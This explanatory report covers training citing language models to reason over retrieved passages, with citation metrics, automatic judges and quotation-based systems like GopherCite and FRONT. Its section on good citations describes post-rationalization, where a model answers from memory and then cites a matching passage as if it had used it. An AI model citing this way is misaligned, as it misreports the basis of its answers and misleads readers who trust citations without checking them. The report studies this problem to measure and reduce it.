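# Training language models to reason over retrieved evidence before they cite it

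## Citing models, retrieved passages and written reasoning

A citing model is a language model that answers a question from passages of text and marks each statement in its answer with the passage that supports it. (A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word.) Commercial services such as Bing Chat and Perplexity answer in this form, which is appealing because a reader who doubts a sentence can check the cited passage. In the basic version, the model reads the passages and writes the cited answer straight away. In newer work, the model first writes out the reasoning that leads from the passages to the answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace and hope that writing it first will make the citations better founded.

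The field is young and has grown fast. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on generating text with traceable evidence, 96 of them from 2024 alone. Not all of these papers use "citation" in the same sense. In *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?*, Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2023) wanted models to cite the parts of their own training data that support what they write. Most researchers have settled for the more tractable task of having the model cite outside text supplied with the question, which, unlike training data, gives it a definite text to reason over.

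### From a question to a cited answer

Citing models build on retrieval-augmented generation, which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a search component, the retriever, to a language model, the generator. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. The retriever also turns the question into a vector, multiplies it with each chunk vector, and returns the few chunks with the highest products. The generator reads the question and these chunks, then writes an answer. The system learned from pairs of questions and answers, without labels showing which chunk was the right one.

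Standard retrieval-augmented generation conditions the answer on the retrieved passages but doesn't produce citations, so a designer who wants them has to add them, as Schreieder and colleagues point out. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) tested one of the simplest ways to do this. A search picks a handful of 100-word passages, which are numbered and listed in the prompt (the text that the model receives as input). The prompt also includes an instruction to cite passages in the answer and two worked examples that show the format. The model replies in ordinary sentences, each followed by up to three passage numbers in square brackets. Each sentence that states a fact counts as one claim. The passages are short so that a person can check them quickly and more of them fit into the prompt.

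Gao and colleagues used an entailment model to score the result without paying human judges. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. The model is a classifier that takes two texts and outputs 1 if the first entails the second and 0 if it does not. For each sentence, they joined all the cited passages into one text and tested whether it entailed the sentence. Joining the passages matters because some claims follow from two passages together but from neither alone. On one set of ambiguous factual questions, when ChatGPT had read the passages before answering, the passages it cited fully supported about 74% of its sentences by this measure. The figure was about 27% when ChatGPT answered from memory and a search then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence.

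A model can read the retrieved passages and still answer without using them. On one standard question set, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the correct answer. A system that can only extract text would have scored zero on those questions, so the generator was drawing at least in part on what it had learned in training. A reader can therefore use a citation number to find the passage to check, but not to determine where the model got the claim. Shaier and colleagues require only that the cited source support the answer. A stricter standard, faithfulness, requires that the model relied on the passage it cites.

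### An invented example

Suppose a user asks how old the designer of the Harlow Bridge was when it opened, and the search returns three passages. This example is invented.

- Passage [1] says that the Harlow Bridge opened in 1932.
- Passage [2] says that the designer of that bridge, Ada Venn, was born in 1881.
- Passage [3] describes another Harlow Bridge, in a different town, which opened in 1923.

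The passages support the claim that Venn was 50 or 51 at the opening [1][2], but none of them states it. A reader has to notice that passage [3] concerns a different bridge, subtract 1881 from 1932, and then notice that neither [1] nor [2] gives Venn's birthday or the exact date of the opening. She was 50 if the bridge opened before her birthday that year, and 51 otherwise. The passages therefore don't establish the answer "51", although the subtraction is correct and both citations point to relevant text. A model that took the date from passage [3] would arrive at 41 or 42, and that answer would look just as well sourced.

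A system that can only copy cannot state the claim. It can show the two sentences that contain the years, but the reader must do the arithmetic and allow for the birthday. Two early systems, GopherCite and Sparrow, had a gap where claims needed several passages or an argument from passage to claim. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) reports this gap for GopherCite, and *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) reports it for Sparrow.

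### Asking for reasoning and training for it

The idea of filling that gap with written steps comes from chain-of-thought prompting. In ordinary prompting by example, the user shows the model a few questions with their answers and then asks a new question. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the working, or chain of thought, between each example question and its answer. In one example, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. Instead of giving only the answer, 11, the example first shows that two cans of three make six and that five and six make 11. With eight such examples in the prompt, large models wrote out their own working on new problems. Accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems in words, more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models. Models below roughly 100 billion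 parameters did not benefit, and tended to write fluent but illogical chains.

Two control experiments by Wei and colleagues are relevant to citation. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of its reasoning, which gave it extra computation but no content. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as ordinary prompting. Reasoning written after an answer cannot have helped produce it, just as a citation added to a finished sentence cannot have helped produce that sentence. Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers and found all but two sound. They took a chain to suggest how the model might have reached its answer, but left open what computation actually supports that answer.

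Chain-of-thought prompting changes only the model's input, not its weights, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Training a model to reason changes the weights, and there are two common ways to do it.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in small steps so that, for a set of example inputs, it gives the desired outputs a higher probability. Teaching reasoning this way requires written reasoning for the model to imitate, and Wei and colleagues cited the cost of producing good examples as a reason to prefer prompting.

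Reinforcement learning needs no output to imitate. The model writes several answers of its own, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and the weights shift towards the answers that scored well. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied this to reasoning in an unusually bare form. For each question the model wrote 16 outputs. A rule gave credit for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning between designated markers, and for nothing else. The training algorithm then compared each reward r_i with the rest of its group:

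A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training made outputs with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew longer although no one had asked for length. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, which is unsurprising because no part of the reward depended on the content of the reasoning. The method also relied on a program being able to check the answer to a competition problem. An answer such as "50 or 51 [1][2]" is harder to check, because someone or something has to judge whether the cited passages establish it.

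By late 2026, prompting a model to reason had become harder to distinguish from training it to reason. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, report that three leading developers now sell flagship models that always reason before they answer, and users cannot turn this off. Weaker models often reason unasked too, and the 29 open-weight models in the study gave long answers about a third of the time even when told not to show any working. Older comparisons are therefore hard to interpret, because in 16 of the 20 published ones that Ariel and colleagues examined, nothing prevented the supposedly direct answer from containing reasoning. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one commercial model gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought prompting over the answers it gave when asked for the answer alone, but 16.0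 points over answers that the experimenters had cut short after a few words. To compare a model that reasons before citing with one that doesn't, researchers need to check that the second answers without reasoning.

In the same study, chain-of-thought prompting added a median of only 0.7 points on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Of the four benchmarks, HotpotQA is the nearest to the Harlow Bridge question. Ariel and colleagues measured correct answers and did not look at citations, so reasoning might still improve the choice of passages without changing accuracy. But the large gains in arithmetic are a poor guide to what to expect here.

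### Why the steps are latent

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Improves Text Generation with Citations in Large Language Models*, were the first to apply chain-of-thought prompting to cited answers. They had to devise the reasoning steps themselves because answering with citations, unlike arithmetic, has no recognised sequence of explicit steps.

An ordinary training example for a citing model contains the question, the passages and the finished answer with its citations, but not the steps in between, such as setting passage [3] aside, subtracting, or considering the birthday. Often even the citations are missing, as in the three question sets that Gao and colleagues used, which had no reference citations. Statisticians call a quantity latent when it helps produce the data but does not appear in them. The link from passage to claim is latent in this sense.

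Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, gave the idea a compact notation, which carries over to citing models with one extension. Let x be the question together with the numbered passages, z the reasoning trace, and y the cited answer. The probability that the model gives the answer y is then a sum over every trace it might have written on the way:

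p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the probability of writing the trace z after reading x, and the second is the probability of giving the answer y after that trace. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) explains that this split is appealing because both factors can be easier to model than going directly from x to y. For example, subtracting one year from another is easy once a trace has put them side by side.

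The sum p(y | x) doesn't distinguish careful traces from muddled ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, given the Harlow Bridge passages, a model writes a careful trace with probability 0.18 and ends with the supported claim. With probability 0.80 it subtracts, stops, and answers "51". With probability 0.02 it writes a muddled trace that never mentions passage [2], but still ends with the supported claim and the correct citations. Then p(y | x) is 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20, with 90% of the correct answers coming from the careful trace and 10% from the muddled one. Training that aims only to raise p(y | x) will strengthen both traces, in those proportions, because both end in the same answer. In practice there are far too many possible traces to write the sum out, so a training method has to work from a small sample of them.

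Phan and colleagues also made the simplifying assumption that the trace determines the answer, so the second factor is always 0 or 1. For example, if the trace ends by naming option (a), the answer is (a). This assumption fits a citing model less well than it fits their own setting, because a citing model writes a separate answer after its trace, with the passages still in its context. It may follow the trace, or it may go back to the passages or its memory and write what it would have written without any trace.

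Related work uses the letter z and the word "latent" differently. Lewis and colleagues use z for the retrieved document, which is latent because no label identifies the right document; in the notation above, the passages are part of x. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), latent reasoning takes place in a series of internal vectors that don't correspond to words. Here, the trace z is latent because it is missing from the training data, but it is ordinary, readable text once a model writes it.

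How can we train a model to write z when the examples contain only x and y? And does a model that writes z before y cite more faithfully than one that copies from the passages in x?

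## Deciding what counts as a good citation

Whether written reasoning improves citations depends on which of three properties makes a citation good. The first is support, which means that anyone who accepts the cited passage must also accept the claim. The second is reliance, which means that the model used the passage when it wrote the claim. The third is the truth of the claim. These properties often occur together, but in the Harlow Bridge example each can hold without the other two.

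- Support alone: suppose the bridge really opened in 1934, and passage [1] repeats a common mistake. A model that picked up the same mistake in training answers "50 or 51" from memory and attaches [1][2]. The passages support the claim, but the model didn't use them, and Venn was really 52 or 53.
- Reliance alone: a model takes 1923 from passage [3], subtracts the 1881 in passage [2], and answers "41 or 42 [2][3]". It used both passages, but [3] is about a different bridge, and the answer is false.
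- Truth alone: a model remembers from training that Venn was 51, which is true because her birthday fell before the opening. It writes "51 [1][2]" without using the passages, which leave open whether she was 50 or 51.

Evaluations can score these properties separately. *ProvenAI* (2026), for example, scores whether the answer matches a reference answer, whether the cited documents are the expected ones, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations.

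The word "faithfulness" is confusing because papers use it differently. In *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026), which describes an entry in a citation-checking competition, it means that the cited passage supports the claim. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues use it to mean that the model relied on the passage, although their definition of a faithful citation also requires support. In this report, a citation is faithful if the model relied on the cited passage, whether or not the passage supports the claim.

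### Is support enough?

Shaier and colleagues require only that a cited source support the answer, because this lets a reader verify the answer even if the source was not the reason the model gave it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls this kind of citation corroborative. Support depends only on the texts, so the same citations would be valid if a different model wrote the same sentence. This makes support convenient to measure, since anyone with the answer and the passages can test it without access to the model.

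The argument assumes that readers check citations. Shaier and colleagues themselves warn that a citation makes people more likely to trust a sentence, and that few will look up every source. Wallat and colleagues add that documents in law and medicine can be so complex that checking is difficult even for a reader who tries. Such a reader has to treat the citation as a report of where the claim came from, which fits Wallat and colleagues' point that attributing something means naming its cause.

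The main concern is post-rationalization, in which a model answers from its training and then looks for a passage that seems to fit. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the search returns one passage saying that Berlin is the capital and another saying that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model may cite the first passage because it matches the answer learned in training. That citation is supported but not faithful, because the model didn't use the passage to reach its answer. The model may also cite the nightlife passage merely because it contains the word "Berlin", in which case the citation is neither supported nor faithful.

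When a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that supports the answer, its output is identical to that of a model that read the answer in the passage. Detecting this post-rationalization therefore takes an experiment on the model, such as adding the words of its claim to another passage and checking whether the citation moves there. Some systems don't require an experiment. For example, when a search attached passages only after ChatGPT had answered from memory, the model cannot have relied on them, even on those that support its sentences.

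Which view is right depends partly on the reader. A reader who opens both passages and does the subtraction doesn't need to know how the model arrived at "50 or 51". Whether the model relied on the passages matters more for claims that nobody checks. Suppose two models both answer "50 or 51" and cite passages that fully support it, but one works from the passages and the other from memory. If an archive then corrects the date in passage [1] to 1934, the first model will answer "52 or 53", while the second will still answer "50 or 51" and cite the same passages.

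### Citation recall and precision

Most evaluations measure support, and many of them use the two scores that Gao and colleagues defined for their benchmark, ALCE. Citation recall measures whether the cited passages together support a sentence, and citation precision measures whether each citation contributes to that support. Let s be a sentence, C the set of passages it cites, and φ(P, s) the entailment model's verdict, 1 or 0, on whether the joined passages P entail s. Then:

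- recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise it is 0.
- A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1. In words, c doesn't support the sentence alone, and the other citations support it without c.
- precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise it is 0.

ALCE averages recall over sentences and precision over citations. Suppose a model writes that Venn was 50 or 51 when the bridge opened and cites [1][2][3]. The three passages together entail the claim, so recall is 1. Precision requires a check on each citation:

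| Citation | Supports the claim alone? | Do the other two support it? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1] | No | No, they don't give the opening year of Venn's bridge | 1 |
| [2] | No | No, they don't give Venn's year of birth | 1 |
| [3] | No | Yes | 0 |

The precision of the answer is therefore 2/3. If the model had written "51" with the same citations, recall would be 0, and so would the precision of every citation. Without the rule that a citation's precision is 0 when its sentence's recall is 0, an unsupported sentence would get perfect precision, because the remaining citations would never support the sentence after one was removed.

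Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, noticed that this definition of "irrelevant" can exclude two citations even when the sentence needs one of them. Suppose a passage [4] also gives 1932 as the opening year, and the model cites [1][2][4]. Passage [1] is now irrelevant because [2] and [4] suffice without it, and [4] is irrelevant because [1] and [2] suffice. Precision falls to 1/3, although removing both passages would leave the sentence without full support. Qian and colleagues instead count a citation as relevant if it supports the sentence alone, or if some of the other citations fall short without it but suffice with it. Under this rule [1], [2] and [4] all count, and [3] still would not.

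The rule for judging citations can affect a precision score more than the choice of model does. On ELI5, a set of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a citation precision of 25% under the ALCE rule and 47% under the revised one. Qian and colleagues report both scores because some uses call for few citations and others for many.

They also relaxed recall, because ALCE penalizes sentences that need no citation, such as one that outlines the answer. Their version excludes any uncited sentence that the retrieved passages, taken together, do not entail. This exempts harmless transitions, but also fabricated claims that the model leaves uncited.

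Gao and colleagues compared the ALCE scores with human annotators' judgements. They agreed in 85.1% of cases for recall and 77.6% for precision. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. Agreement was lower for precision partly because the entailment model outputs only yes or no, whereas the annotators could mark a passage as partly supporting a sentence.

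Human and automatic scores agreed much better when averaged over a whole system. On ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT's recall was 74.7 according to human judges and 75.3 according to the entailment model. The exception was a system that wrote four answers and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. This raised the automatic score by 8.6 points but the human score by only 4.6. So selecting answers by the metric inflated it even without any training.

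### What an average can hide

A citation score doesn't measure whether the answer is useful. Gao and colleagues showed that a system can get almost perfect citation recall and precision by returning the top retrieved passage as its answer and citing it. They therefore score fluency and correctness separately, and such shortcuts do badly on one or the other.

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, combine several qualities in one number, the Trust-Score:

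Trust-Score = (answer correctness + correct refusal + citation quality) / 3

Each part is based on F1 scores. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Answer correctness measures how many of the reference answer's claims the model gives, counting only those the retrieved passages support. Correct refusal measures whether the model answers when the passages support at least one reference claim and declines when they support none. Citation quality combines ALCE recall and precision.

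Trust-Score leaves out claims that are missing from the passages, so a model gets no credit for supplying them from memory. But a model that remembers a claim and then finds a matching passage still gets full credit for both the claim and the citation, so Trust-Score does not test whether the model relied on the passages.

The average can also give similar scores to systems that behave very differently. The table shows results from Song and colleagues on 948 ambiguous factual questions. The passages contained answers to 610 of them. The FRONT method trains a model to ground its answers in the passages and cite them.

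| Model and method | Questions answered | Answer correctness | Correct refusal | Citation quality | Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompted with examples | 1.5% | 3.0 | 28.6 | 86.5 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, answering from memory, citations added later | 77.5% | 33.0 | 53.3 | 28.0 | 38.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompted with examples | 92.1% | 58.9 | 54.3 | 75.5 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained with FRONT | 86.4% | 64.6 | 60.1 | 58.3 | 61.0 |

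To tell whether a method improves citations, readers need the separate parts of Trust-Score as well as the overall score. When prompted with examples, Llama 3 answered about 14 of the 948 questions and cited well in those answers. Its Trust-Score is nearly the same as that of the version that answered most questions and cited badly. The two Qwen systems differ by two points in Trust-Score but by 17 points in citation quality.

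### Errors of automatic judges

Newer evaluations often replace the small entailment model with a general language model that follows written instructions for judging support. These judges have known weaknesses too. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) lists a preference for their own output, sensitivity to irrelevant features such as length, and inconsistent verdicts.

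The judges tend to be too strict about support. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight judges on 624 pairs of a claim and a cited web page. They had deliberately introduced errors into many of the claims, and a human reviewer checked the reference verdicts. The judges rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims. They rarely accepted a corrupted claim, and caught about 86% of even the subtlest kinds of error. No judge was reliably better than the others at assessing support, although the most expensive cost 49 times as much as the cheapest. All the pairs came from a single document, and only about 115 were supported, so the exact rates are uncertain.

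An older model, GPT-4o, was stricter still with real citations from computer science papers. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that it accepted only 16–17% of the correct citations when given the cited paper's abstract, and 36–38% when given the full text. It accepted no incorrect ones. Choi and colleagues attribute the mistaken rejections to a lack of specialist knowledge, which left the model unable to allow for small differences in terminology.

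This strictness could bias a comparison between reasoning and copying. Almost any judge will accept a sentence copied from passage [1]. To accept that Venn was 50 or 51, a judge has to combine two passages, subtract, and allow for the birthday. If it misses a step, it will mark a supported claim as unsupported, and the model that reasoned will score worse than the one that copied. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ALCE's questions don't cover mathematical or multi-step reasoning, so its agreement figures don't show how often this happens.

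### Claims stronger than their evidence

Judges also have trouble with a claim that goes slightly beyond its source. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, call this "citation laundering", because a real and relevant citation makes an excessive claim look justified. They distinguish five ways in which a claim can be too strong:

- Relation: the source reports that a drug is associated with a side effect, and the answer says that the drug causes it.
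- Certainty: the source says that men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague, and the answer says that they were.
- Scope: the source describes a trial in children with one form of prolonged seizure, and the answer applies it to patients with prolonged seizures in general.
- Time: the source makes a prediction or describes a particular date, and the answer presents it as current fact.
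- Number: the source puts Ebola's reproduction number, the average number of people one patient infects, at 1.5 to 2.0, and the answer says 2.0.

"Venn was 51" is an error of the last kind, even if it is true. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to ignore whether a claim was true and judge only whether the cited passage supported its wording.

The main results on the ForceBench benchmark use 198 of its 229 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, which justifies one claim but not the slightly stronger one. A judge passes if it scores the justified claim higher. With ordinary instructions to assess support, four recent judges failed on 47.2% of the pairs overall, while a crude count of the words shared by claim and passage failed on only 32.8%. Ties count as failures, which puts the judges at a disadvantage because choosing from a few fixed verdicts produces ties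 more often than counting words does.

Under that rule, a judge fails if it rejects both claims or accepts both, so the result is compatible with the strictness that Leung and colleagues found. In either case, a writer cannot use the judge to decide which wording to keep.

When Wang and colleagues told the judges to consider whether the evidence justified the strength of the claim, the failure rate fell to 24.5%. It was 50.9% when the instructions contained irrelevant criteria, so the improvement did not come just from a more detailed prompt. The judges found differences in number, time and certainty harder to detect than a change from association to cause, which often shows in a single word. Wang and colleagues selected their pairs to test judges, so these figures don't measure how often citing models overstate their sources. The competition described in *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* now has a separate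 label for overstatement, which applies to 375 of its 2,162 training examples.

### How often citations support their claims

The available figures for leading models measure whether a cited page supports the sentence, not whether the model relied on the page to write it. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues gave 14 models web search and asked them to write cited reports on research questions. A language model then compared each cited sentence with the linked page. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant. The share of citations that supported their sentences ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

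Support fell as the models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, support dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The cited pages remained relevant. Onweller and colleagues think the models lose track of which source said what as material accumulates, but did not test this directly.

The true rates of support may be somewhat higher. Onweller and colleagues checked 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand, but later work by Leung and colleagues, from the same company, suggests that such judges reject many good citations. Onweller and colleagues' software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover.

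Scores differ considerably on other tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another, from 2026, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

Part of the spread may come from how each test treats partial support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real papers in three open-weight models' answers to unsolved biomedical questions. The cited paper supported the claim in 37% of cases, supported it partly in 47%, and did not support it in 16%. A judge that can only answer yes or no must count each partly supported claim as either supported or unsupported, so it could report a support rate anywhere from 37% to 84% for the same citations.

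## The simplest method: copying the retrieved text

When a model turns "may have been more susceptible" into "were more susceptible", the error comes from rewording the source. A model that copies its source word for word avoids this kind of error. A program can also check the copy by searching the passage for the same string, without an entailment model or a judge. Gao and colleagues' system that returned the top passage as its answer had almost perfect citations. Written reasoning is therefore useful only if it achieves something that copying does not.

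Models don't always copy text exactly unless they are made to. In a small test in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), four large models extracted parents' concerns from ten interview transcripts and gave a quotation for each. About 95% of the quotations from DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick appeared word for word in the transcript, compared with 47% for GPT-5.4 and 41% for Gemini 3 Flash. Ignoring differences in punctuation raises the last two figures to 59% each. The prompt asked for concerns in the parent's own words but didn't say that the quotations had to be exact, so the test measures what models do by default.

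### GopherCite: a claim with a quotation attached

GopherCite, which DeepMind built in 2022, made misquotation impossible. Menick and colleagues gave its answers a fixed format of a claim, the title of a web page, and a quotation from that page, with special characters marking where each part began and ended. The model worded the claim freely, but inside the quotation the sampling program allowed only words that continued an exact stretch of the page. Without this constraint, the largest model still quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after a short round of fine-tuning.

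For a question q and retrieved pages c, the format splits the probability of a complete answer into two factors:

P(claim, quotation | q, c) = P(claim | q, c) · P(quotation | claim, q, c)

The model writes the claim first, so the quotation cannot have helped produce it. The quotation is therefore no evidence that the model relied on the pages in its input, though it may well have. Menick and colleagues acknowledged that they did not try to guarantee that it had.

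No good training examples existed in this format, so Menick and colleagues prompted Gopher, the 280-billion-parameter model behind GopherCite, to write tens of thousands of answers and paid raters to pick out the good ones. About 5,000 went into the fine-tuning set.

The raters judged whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether it was "supported", meaning that the quotation alone was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. An answer could meet one standard but not the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that strawberries are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page to that effect. Raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible, since it doesn't explain why the seeds are on the outside.

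Raters also chose between pairs of answers. Menick and colleagues used 33,242 rated pairs to train a reward model, a smaller language model whose score predicts which answer people will prefer. It also learned to predict whether an answer was both supported and plausible. Its input included the quotation but not the rest of the page, to match what a user would see, so it could not detect a quotation that means something else in context.

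To answer a question, GopherCite wrote up to 64 candidate answers, each from a single search result, and returned the one with the highest score, a step known as reranking. Menick and colleagues also used the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. If the best candidate scored below a set threshold, GopherCite replied "I don't know".

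The table shows how often raters found the answers both supported and plausible when GopherCite had to answer every question.

| Version of GopherCite | Short factual questions | "How" and "why" questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Fine-tuned, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, reranked | 74.8% (best of 64) | 66.9% (best of 16) |

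For comparison, reference answers with evidence chosen by human annotators scored 83.5% on the short questions. Reranking helped more than reinforcement learning, and on the short questions the two together did no better than reranking alone. Menick and colleagues suspected that reinforcement learning had made the candidates more alike, leaving less to choose from. The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, so each figure has a margin of error of 6 to 8 points. The "how" and "why" questions were also easier than usual to support, because the top-rated human answer to each included a link. When GopherCite declined the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, its rates rose above 90% on the short questions and 80% on the "how" and "why" questions.

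GopherCite did much worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. Raters found 59.3% of its answers supported and plausible, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. This is partly because the model has to quote a source. If no web page states that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, the model cannot support the true answer. Menick and colleagues thought the problem would ease if a model could also argue from common sense.

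### Sparrow: evidence before the answer

Sparrow, a dialogue system that DeepMind built later in 2022, wrote a search query, received a fragment of up to 500 characters from a web page, and then wrote its reply. The user saw the fragment beside the reply. The model therefore had the displayed evidence in its input before it replied, rather than picking out a quotation afterwards, but it could still ignore the evidence and answer from memory.

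Glaese and colleagues reported that when Sparrow gave evidence with a factual reply, raters judged the reply supported and plausible 78% of the time. In a new round of ratings on GopherCite's "how" and "why" questions, Sparrow scored 54% and GopherCite 59%. The difference was well within the margin of error, even though Sparrow was a quarter of GopherCite's size.

Each of Sparrow's replies drew on only one fragment of evidence. Glaese and colleagues believed that multistep reasoning was the best way to overcome this limit, and that it would also give people a trace they could read. They noticed that Sparrow frequently copied its evidence verbatim, too. Its training already included 23 plain-language rules, such as one against threatening statements, and they expected that more rules could reduce the copying.

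### Copying first and writing second

By 2024, researchers had begun to have the model copy out the relevant text before writing the answer in its own words. The copied text can therefore influence the answer, unlike GopherCite's quotations, which came after it.

*Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces FRONT, a training method of this kind. Given a question and five passages, the model lists quotations with their passage numbers and then writes an answer that cites those passages. To get training data, Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT write cited answers to real search queries and discarded the uninformative and poorly supported ones, which left nearly 8,000. ChatGPT then extracted the text in the cited passages that supported each statement. ChatGPT therefore chose the quotations after writing the answers,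 whereas the model learned to write the quotations first.

After this first stage, the model's answers sometimes failed to match its quotations, so Huang and colleagues added a second stage, preference training, which makes the better of two outputs more probable relative to the worse. Both outputs in each pair began with the same quotations, but one continued with the good answer and the other with a poorer answer by a small model. The table gives citation F1, which combines citation recall and precision, on the three question sets of the ALCE benchmark.

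| Model | Ambiguous factual questions | "How" and "why" questions | Questions with a list of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, prompted | 71.2 | 48.2 | 20.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on cited answers only | 65.6 | 41.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to quote first | 67.4 | 46.2 | 22.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, with preference training as well | 73.6 | 56.9 | 24.8 |

Quoting before answering raised the score by 1 to 5 points, and preference training added another 2 to 11. The comparison did not include a model that had preference training but did not quote, so copying may have contributed little to the larger gain. The answers became hardly more correct.

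FRONT also lacks GopherCite's guarantee that quotations are exact. Human annotators checked samples from the three question sets and found that 86% to 94% of the quotations came from the passage the model named.

*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) tied each sentence more closely to its copied text. The model first copies relevant spans, and a program drops any span that it cannot find in the sources. The model then sorts the remaining spans into groups, one for each sentence it will write. It writes the sentences one by one, each from its own group, and cites that group. When answering questions, the model cited between 48 and 65 tokens (words or pieces of words) per sentence with this method, down from more than 2,000.

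Slobodkin and colleagues compared a prompted version, which did the grouping and writing in a single output, with a model that cited whole documents. For answers to questions, human judges found that the cited spans fully supported 94.4% of the prompted version's sentences, compared with 87.6% for the model citing whole documents. Checking took 35 seconds instead of 59. For summaries of several documents, the prompted version reduced checking time from 47 seconds to 22, but only 79.9% of its sentences were fully supported, compared with 89.3% for the other model.

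About 42% of the unsupported sentences in the summaries were partly supported by their spans, and the missing detail was often in the same sentence of the source or the next one. The model still had the surrounding text in its input while it wrote, and evidently used some of it, so selecting text first doesn't confine a model to what it selected. The method also needs a capable model. When Slobodkin and colleagues fine-tuned a small model for the same steps, an entailment model found only about half of its answer sentences supported, compared with 89% for the prompted version.

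### What models learn when copying pays

Copying can also make an answer worse to read. In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang asked human judges to assess four commercial services on 1,450 queries (*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, 2023). On average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The answers people found most useful tended to have the least precise citations (a correlation of −0.96). Liu and colleagues suspected that copying was behind this. A page usually supports text copied or closely paraphrased from it, but that text is less useful if it doesn't fit the question or the rest of the answer. With only four services in the study, other differences between them could explain the pattern just as well.

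More recently, researchers have disagreed about whether models should copy more. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, argue that they should. On 839 questions with supplied text, they found that models that copied more made fewer claims that the text did not support. They then prompted models to copy heavily, using three methods. The strictest only reorders sentences from the text, another adds short links between them, and the third revises a draft until it contains enough copying. They used preference training on 365 examples to teach models to favour the best of these answers over ordinary ones.

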